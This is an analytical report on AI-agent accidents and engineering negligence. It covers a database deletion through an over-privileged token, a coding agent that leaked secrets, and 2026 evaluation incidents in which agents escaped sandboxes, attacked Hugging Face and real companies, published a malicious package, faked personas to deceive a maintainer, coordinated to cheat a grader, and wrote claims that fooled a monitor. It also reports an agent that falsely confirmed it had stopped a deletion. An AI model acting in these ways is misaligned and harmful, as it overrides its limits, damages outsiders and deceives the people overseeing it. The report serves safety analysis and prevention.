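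The deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to have gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. After more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

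Abdelwahab, a member of Railway's staff, reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that everything was eventually recovered. But nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. Preventing the accident required a credential that could change only web addresses.

### Unsafe defaults

Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that "the path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the work required. On either account, a customer who accepted the default got a dangerous token without a clear warning.

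Railway had also set different defaults for people and programs. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately and permanently. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now applies to both.

Another kind of default determines what a system does when something is missing. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a coding assistant whose instructions sent it to a settings file for one access token. The file also contained live passwords. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it met a fresh copy of the project without the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed still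 more passwords. (Environment variables are settings that programs on a computer share.)

By the time anyone noticed, the company could only replace the passwords. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the assistant would have had no access to the other secrets and would have stopped searching when the file was missing. The example comes from NordLayer, which sells security products and doesn't name the customer.

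### Assumptions that no longer hold

Abdelwahab admits that the assumptions behind Railway's system "are getting stretched". The system was built for engineers who knew why they were deleting something, and for scripts that did the same thing every time. An agent works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift.

A password in a forgotten file is a modest risk if only a few trusted employees use the computer and none of them is looking for it, but a much larger one once an agent can search every file and work out what the password opens. The risk grows with each more capable model, even if nobody touches the file, so a company can't assume that a permission it reviewed two years ago is still safe.

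Many companies also assume that a person who must approve each command will stop the dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 users of its coding agent, Claude Code, by replacing one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. @IT reports that only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

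Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because the classifier lets its agent work with fewer interruptions. But the figure for people suggests that human approval is a weak main safeguard for any company. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests, though most of those are probably harmless.

### Malfunction or loss of control?

Not every accident with an AI agent is a loss of control. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a small bug in AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. It had an operator's permissions and decided to delete and rebuild the environment. The Decoder reports that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours, and quotes an employee who called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

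Amazon attributes the December outage to misconfigured access controls and calls it user error. It denies that the other outage affected its cloud business. It says the December fault affected one service in one of 39 regions, no customer asked about it, and any developer tool could have caused it. The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because a badly configured role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. If any tool could have caused the outage, it was also easier to foresee. Amazon's staff restored the service and little harm resulted, so this was an ordinary malfunction. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

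CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) describes a more troubling case, which a Claude Code user reported in October 2026. A helper agent tried to clear temporary files, but an error in its command made it delete personal files and projects. The user ordered it to stop and received confirmation that it had, but the deletion continued, lasting about 50 minutes in all. Claude Code then found that the main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was wrong, although the folders were empty. Checking that the process had ended and counting the files would have exposed the false confirmation and the missing files.

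| Accident | Time available | Could people stop it? | Result | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reversed sign | One training run | The researchers were asleep | A bad experimental model | No, because the harm was slight |
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours | Yes, but they acted late | Extremist posts to a large public | Brief, if at all |
| Replit | Unknown | Not before the deletion | Data recovered, work lost | Yes, but minor |
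| PocketOS | 9 seconds | No | Days of disruption, data recovered | Yes |
| Amazon's Kiro | 13 hours | They restored the service | One service down in one region | No |
| Claude Code | About 50 minutes | The stop command failed | Most of 116 GB lost | Yes |

Only the Claude Code case, which rests on one user's report, resembles a hostile takeover, because the system kept destroying its owner's files after he ordered it to stop. All the losses in the table were local, and Stix and colleagues would call them deviations, though deviations can still be permanent. In another case from October, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

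### What makes a mistake negligent

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to prevent a harm that a sensible person in the same position would have foreseen. A bad result alone doesn't prove negligence, and a person can be negligent despite having good intentions.

Experience changes what people can foresee. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and within hours it began posting racist messages. Scott and Yampolskiy class this as accidental and "preventable with some difficulty". That was generous even for 2016, and by 2025 no company could plausibly claim to be surprised when a chatbot on the same network, told to match the tone of the posts around it, repeated the worst of them.

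Railway had a more recent warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum. A customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion by a program is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applies only on the website. The company's documentation contained the same warning. Railway may not have expected an agent to go looking for a token, but it knew that if an agent sent a delete command, the volume would be lost immediately and permanently.

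Foreseeing a harm doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it at any price. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to weigh the two, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

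Suppose a company could restrict its agents' network access for $50,000 a year. Without the restriction, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs $20 million. The expected yearly loss is

0.01 × $20,000,000 = $200,000,

four times the cost of the restriction, so the company is negligent if it does nothing. This assumes that the restriction always works. If it prevents only a fraction *f* of these accidents, the right comparison is *B* < *f* × *P* × *L*, and here the restriction is worth its cost only if it prevents at least a quarter of them.

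### Why the numbers are hard to find

A company with a new kind of agent has almost no accident record from which to estimate risk, whereas an insurer can estimate the risk of a warehouse fire from decades of fires. If the company has run comparable agents for a combined *n* years without an accident, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly probability of an accident is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 accident-free years, that probability could still be as high as 3 per cent, for an expected loss of $600,000 a year.

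At $20 million per accident, a fully effective restriction stops being worth $50,000 when *P* falls below 0.25 per cent. To be confident of that, the company would need

3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200

combined years without an accident. It would probably replace the model several times before it had them, and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one. An attacker can also raise *P* overnight by discovering an input that reliably causes the accident.

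The loss is no easier to estimate. Crane's company lost the data, but car-rental firms and their customers bore much of the disruption. For very powerful systems, rare disasters may account for most of the expected loss. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster adds $1 million to the expected loss, while a one-in-10-million chance adds only $10,000. We have no data that would let us tell which probability is right. A company that caused such a disaster also could not pay for it.

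Hand's formula is still useful when a precaution takes little effort. Railway didn't need a precise estimate of *P* to justify extending its website's 48-hour delay to programs, which it did within about a week of the accident. Testing the reward's sign would also have been worthwhile for OpenAI in 2019, but staying up all night to watch a small experiment probably wouldn't have been.

Hand's barge case also bears on whether PocketOS shares the blame for its loss, because Hand was deciding the same question about the owner of the sunken barge. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with a different provider, probably at little cost. Mondaq's legal commentary on the accident, *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, lists four preventable failures: a token with too many permissions, deletion without confirmation, backups kept beside the data, and no human approval. It argues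 that a human employee could have done the same damage. The controls would not have stopped an employee either, but most employees would not have searched unrelated files for a password and used it to delete something nobody had asked them to delete.

### What the law requires

In the United States, negligence law comes mainly from state courts. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused damage. Juries usually consider what a reasonable person would have done, and rarely use Hand's formula. Common practice is relevant but not decisive. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugs liable because the tugs had no working radios to receive warning of a storm, although few tugs carried radios. A company that gives its agents administrator credentials therefore can't escape liability just because its competitors do the same. But many states restrict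 negligence claims for purely financial losses, and software contracts often limit what a supplier must pay. A business in PocketOS's position might recover little even if it could prove carelessness.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, makes liability for defective products strict. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness, so they don't have to argue about what the manufacturer should have foreseen or spent. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product.

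Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that weak security can make a product defective under the directive, and that the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited the weakness. The manufacturer is also liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses. Individuals can claim for destroyed data unless they used it professionally. Companies can't claim, so the directive would not have helped PocketOS, but it could help someone if a faulty agent deleted their family photographs.

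Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that in late October Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years. Britain is still at the consultation stage on a similar change, and the consultation closes on 14 January 2027.

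The EU has no law to make negligence claims over AI easier. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital components to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The reporting deadline runs from when a manufacturer learns of the problem, so manufacturers need a register of every version still in use, according to an interview summarised by Help Net Security. They would probably not have to report an accidental deletion that involved no security breach.

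The AI Act requires more of systems it classes as high-risk. They must withstand errors and faults, resist outsiders' attempts to alter them, and allow people to intervene or stop them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk systems. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a company's database.

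These rules don't apply yet. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Italy has meanwhile made it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or public safety. Its decree also lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise.

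## Were the 2026 testing accidents bad engineering or the AI's own doing?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents attacked outside computer systems during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the most advanced models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those systems, but testers at all three organizations had left the agents a way onto the internet. These accidents are probably the best public evidence on whether anyone can tell careless engineering from a model's own learned aims.

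All three organisations were measuring how well models can hack, which helps developers decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string of text, the flag. Testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would hide what the model can do. This is reasonable as long as the agent can reach only the practice system.

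### OpenAI's shared package service

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to capture a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but they could all reach Artifactory, a service that fetched software packages from the internet and supplied them to the agents. OpenAI had also given many of the agents the same Artifactory credential, so an agent could leave files there for others to read. An agent that took control of Artifactory could also use its internet connection.

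Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. The agents turned Artifactory into a message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

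The tests ran without the standing instructions, filters and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses for its customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

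Staff also had several earlier chances to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | Let the runs continue |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through Artifactory and probing the network | Decided that it did not have to stop the test |
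| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and staff found that agents had gained an administrator's powers | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | The tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet within about a day | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
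| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, the parts of Hugging Face's live service that process datasets. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. The leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know how much the message board mattered, although another team had seen it in May.

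This was a loss of control even though OpenAI could have halted the tests at any moment, because its staff did not know that they needed to. Operators in Barrett and colleagues' analysis can similarly lose control without any part of the system breaking. On 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, so the system was briefly working against its operators. OpenAI shut it down within days, and Stix and colleagues would probably still call it a deviation.

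In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, looked into what the agents were trying to do. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face, hoping its files would show them how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check.

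### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. It found three incidents in July and a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither had checked every possible route to the internet before the tests began, and the instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

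In each case, something else went wrong with the exercise as well.

| Model | What went wrong | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company in four separate runs, copied user data and deleted an account |
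| Claude Mythos 5 | The practice company's documents mentioned a package that did not exist on PyPI | Published a malicious package under that name |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |

The malicious package ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these companies leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

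These incidents were smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent, and none of the agents tried to hide what it had done. But Anthropic took longer to notice. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, about seven months before anyone found it, and the first two victims Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions either.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download the tools they needed. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

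AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only an alert human prevented it. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour.

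No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, because none needed to. The faulty task descriptions don't explain all of the misbehavior, since in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution and misbehaved anyway.

In AISI's tests, under similar conditions, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did nothing wrong in a combined 44 runs. If the open connection were the whole explanation, the models should have behaved more alike. The comparison is imperfect because AISI does not report which models got the faulty descriptions, and some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

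### How the explanations changed

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (giving the model the right aims). It argued that the models had reason to think everything they encountered was part of the exercise, because their instructions ruled out internet access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had exploited unknown flaws to get out. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped on its own.

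A month later, the company had changed its explanation. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes it as blaming a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. Anthropic's full assessment in September calls these biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when this could do harm. Anthropic admits that in July it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, but it still maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

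The September assessment is more believable than the first, partly because it is more embarrassing for Anthropic, which sells models and would rather blame a network setting than a model.

OpenAI also blames both causes. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Early accounts blamed the agents less. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be accurate, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others.

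### Did the models make an honest mistake?

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by rewinding the records of the incidents to a point shortly before a harmful step, changing what the model saw, and letting it continue from there many times.

| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened |
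|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from 11, but went outside the sandbox just as often (about 45 per cent) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that it had reached the live internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
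| Mythos 5 | A reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope | It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three steps earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It carried on in 67 per cent of reruns, against 69 per cent without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It carried on in 23 per cent, mostly just reading data |
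| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It stopped every time |
| Research model | Permission to give up if the exercise had broken | It gave up every time, within four steps of losing its target |

Mythos 5 does not appear to have made an honest mistake. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but in the same reasoning it decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed the evidence from the run to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps.

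Opus 4.7 made a different error. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. When researchers paused the run and asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. The research model looks worse than it did in July, because when Anthropic reran the moment at which it had stopped, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. The victim may therefore have been lucky that the model stopped the first time.

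The same experiments also count against the testers. A sentence about scope would have stopped Opus 4.7, and a working way to give up would probably have stopped the research model. The Opus 4.6 version needed even less persuasion to stop, because it tried to abandon the task eight times before its budget ran out. The harness led a model that was trying to quit to break into a stranger's computer.

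OpenAI found something similar when it repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and harness that its customers get. In early tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The weights were the same, so much of the behaviour depended on the software and instructions around the models.

The reruns have limits. Each starts partway through an attack the model has already begun, which may make the model more likely to continue. Anthropic also relied on other models to grade most of the results.

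### Newer models

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the broken exercise, which could not be solved within the permitted systems, and tested several models on it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. Bad engineering alone would not explain such a large difference between models.

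The newer models' behaviour was also more excusable, because they did harm only after writing that the environment was fake, and this time they were right. An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in an ordinary broken exercise are probably lower.

Even so, a better model is poor protection for a company that runs many tests. If each run in a broken exercise had a 33 per cent chance of severe harm, and the runs were independent, ten runs would have a

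1 − 0.67¹⁰ ≈ 98 per cent

chance of at least one severely harmful action. The rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent before ten runs carried only a 1 per cent risk. Checking that the exercise has no internet connection takes far less work than training a model that reliable.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to hack anything, but its own results give some reason to doubt that. In simulated software and data jobs that a model could finish only by crossing its sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

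### Where the bad habits came from

A model learns its aims in training, which people design. OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to faulty exercises. On 8 May, for example, it unintentionally set an agent an impossible task by giving it a spreadsheet exercise that depended on online files while blocking its internet access. The agent looked for a way out through Artifactory and failed, but in other exercises agents succeeded by going out of bounds, and the training program rewarded them for it. One agent had to set the time on a social media post, found no button for this, and gave itself full control of the machine. This kind of probing became more common as training went on.

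Anthropic made a more deliberate choice when it released a version of Mythos 5 without training that rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete impossible tasks. It had also made a version with this training, but staff found the other more pleasant to use, and tests at the time showed only a small difference in behaviour. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of it scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. The missing training explains only part of the problem, however. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and mild forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

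Another experiment supports the idea that models learn this behaviour from badly built exercises. Anthropic gave eight of its ordinary models the chance to carry out a simplified, simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none did. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38 per cent of runs.

Nobody can yet inspect a training exercise and reliably predict what habits a model will carry from it into other situations, so calling misaligned aims just another engineering mistake goes too far. Anthropic had evidence that its practice tasks might make the model lazy and little evidence that they would help, and reasonable people could have made the same choice.

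OpenAI's incident also makes it harder to separate learned aims from malicious instructions. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if somebody in charge had approved. The message worked like a prompt injection, except that no human attacker wrote it.

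### Which change would have prevented the harm?

One way to assign causes is to ask which single change would have prevented the harm and who could have made that change at the time.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open route to the internet | Yes, if Artifactory had none either | Yes | Yes | The testers, and Irregular in Anthropic's case |
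| Stopping at the first warning | Yes, if the tests had stayed off until staff closed every route | Staff had no warning | Staff acted on the first alert | OpenAI |
| Solvable tasks or a working way to give up | Probably, for many agents | Yes for Opus 4.6, probably for the research model | In some runs | The testers |
| Clear instructions about scope | Doubtful, since the agents knowingly broke the rules they had | Probably for Opus 4.7, less surely for Mythos 5 | Unknown | The testers |
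| A better-behaved model | Probably | Less harm, but perhaps not none | Less harm, but perhaps not none | The developers, without a method they could rely on |

The test rarely picks out one cause, because the accidents needed several things to go wrong together. An agent had to have a route out, be willing to use it, and go unnoticed while it did. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the accident. The possible changes differ in how difficult they were and how much the people responsible already knew, and both also matter in deciding legal negligence.

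Anthropic's incidents were mainly engineering failures by this standard. Both Anthropic and Irregular could easily have checked the connection, and doing so would have prevented all four. Mythos 5's biased reasoning made one of them much worse and might also have defeated a second safeguard. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of that incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model had written convincing claims that everything was simulated. With those claims removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

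OpenAI is more to blame for its decisions than for its sandbox. It had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. But a team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, and by 27 June staff knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and explore the network. OpenAI could have kept the tests off until Artifactory was disconnected from the internet, though this would have delayed some research. However, these agents were more determined than any of Anthropic's, and a similar group might well have escaped a stronger sandbox.

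The model's share of the responsibility looks largest at AISI, where most models with similar access behaved well. But AISI could have limited its agents to the few websites they needed tools from, and the faulty task descriptions were AISI's mistake.

This test should count only changes that leave the system able to do its job. Otherwise the engineers would nearly always be at fault, however badly the model behaved, because someone can always disconnect a computer. A hacking exercise with a practice target does not need the open internet, so isolation counts. A customer's agent that books travel or fixes live software does need it and would be useless if isolated. If Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger during a job like that, the remaining options would have been narrower permissions, closer supervision and a better model. Behaviour that is a secondary cause in a laboratory could therefore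 be the main cause in ordinary work.

### Independent findings and OpenAI's September pause

Outsiders have checked only part of this evidence. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts and six days at its offices. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but not how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards were adequate, which are the two questions in dispute about the cause. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it may have made the other agents look better than they were.

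Anthropic has agreed to a broader METR investigation of its four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the period in question. AISI also plans an outside review. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

OpenAI had paused some training in the summer to strengthen the security of its research systems. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it disclosed in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had just spent weeks closing such routes but had not closed them all. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had warned a few weeks earlier that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

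## What engineering practice prevents loss of control by negligence?

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants first look on paper for gaps like the one OpenAI missed. They use hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could do harm. With traditional methods, they examine each part separately to work out what would happen if it broke. These methods work less well for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which an alarm went off as it should have but staff let the test continue.

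### Treating an accident as a failure of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with such accidents in mind. It is the method behind Barrett and colleagues' analysis of AI accidents as failures of control, and it has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to what, and what information comes back.
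3. Work out how each command, or control action, could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is unnecessary, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time.

Suppose a team wants to test whether an agent can break into a practice server. The loss to prevent is damage to an outsider's computer, and the hazard is that the agent can reach one. The team's two control actions are granting network access and halting the run.

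| Control action | How it could be unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant network access** | Not given when necessary | The task needs an online file, so the agent looks for a way out | Check before each run that the agent can do the task with the access it has |
| | Given when unnecessary | A setting leaves the internet open, although the practice server is local | Block everything by default and have someone justify each exception |
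| | Given too early | The connection opens before anyone is watching | Open no connection until the monitor is receiving data |
| | Lasts too long | Access for installing tools stays open for the whole run | Close the connection automatically after installation |
| **Halt the run** | Not given when necessary | Staff see an alert but can't agree on what it means | Stop the run if nobody can explain the alert within a fixed time |
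| | Given when unnecessary | False alarms stop so many runs that staff start to ignore them | Count false alarms, and save each run's progress so that a halt costs little |
| | Given too late | The order arrives after the agent has copied the data | Set a maximum time from alert to halt, and measure it |
| | Ends too soon | Staff restart the run before they have found the route out | Have a named person approve the restart after a new isolation test |

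At least four of these eight things went wrong at OpenAI. The spreadsheet task of 8 May depended on files the agent couldn't reach. Staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June, restarted them on 7 July with a route still open, and took hours to halt them on 19 July.

The fourth step is to look for reasons why someone might make a dangerous decision. For example, a team might ignore an alert because it believes, based only on a settings page, that the sandbox has no internet connection. In STPA, the controller's beliefs about the system are called its process model, and a wrong one can make a dangerous decision look sensible. The team therefore adds another requirement, that whoever answers the alert should see the result of the latest connection test as well as the setting.

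Barrett and colleagues add a table of prompts for this step that links features of AI to the ways control can fail. One prompt is that a model whose goals differ from those its designers intended may obey a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. Another is that people and AI act at different speeds, which makes commands with the wrong timing or duration especially hard to avoid. Engineers analysing a particular system can read the table from effect to cause, and policymakers looking for something to regulate can read it from cause to effect.

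As evidence for STPA, Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier application to an AI system, in which it identified causes that less structured methods may miss. But they did not compare it with other structured methods, and they warn that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their detailed work covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system already in operation. It leaves out development, groups of cooperating agents and malicious people. OpenAI's July accident involved hundreds of cooperating agents during development, so Barrett and colleagues' table would have to be extended to cover it.

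### Layers that fail separately

Most of these requirements can fail too, so engineers use several layers of protection. Suppose the test has a sandbox, a network firewall and a monitor that can stop the run, and each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million uses. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator password. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each layer also fails by itself with probability 0.009. The total is about

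0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or once in a thousand uses, which is a thousand times worse. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Reducing the shared causes from 10 per cent of failures to 1 per cent would bring the figure down to about once in 10,000. These are invented numbers, and a capable agent may search for the shared cause, so the real rate under attack could be much higher.

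OpenAI's safeguards had shared causes of failure. According to OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets from a single store on 19 July. These included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool, so the theft that gave the agents access to more systems could also have helped them interfere with the monitoring.

The company now wants several independent controls for each security goal, and assumes that any one of them may fail. For risky research jobs, it describes two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computer cluster. It has also added controls meant to stop a job from changing its own network boundaries. But in September a single misconfiguration let a model onto the internet. Either the second layer wasn't yet in place on that route or it had the same gap.

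### Testing isolation

A sandbox set to "no internet access" may still be able to reach the internet. To check, testers have to try to connect from inside the sandbox, using every service the agent can reach. They should do this before the run and again after any change to the network. They should also leave one harmless connection open on purpose, because if the test misses it, a finding of no other open connections can't be trusted.

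Like Anthropic, OpenAI was a customer of Irregular and relied on a description of its exercises. OpenAI reports that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar incident, in which the instructions ruled out internet access but a misconfiguration allowed it. The fictional target again had the same name as a real website. One connection test on the shared setup might have protected the customers of both developers.

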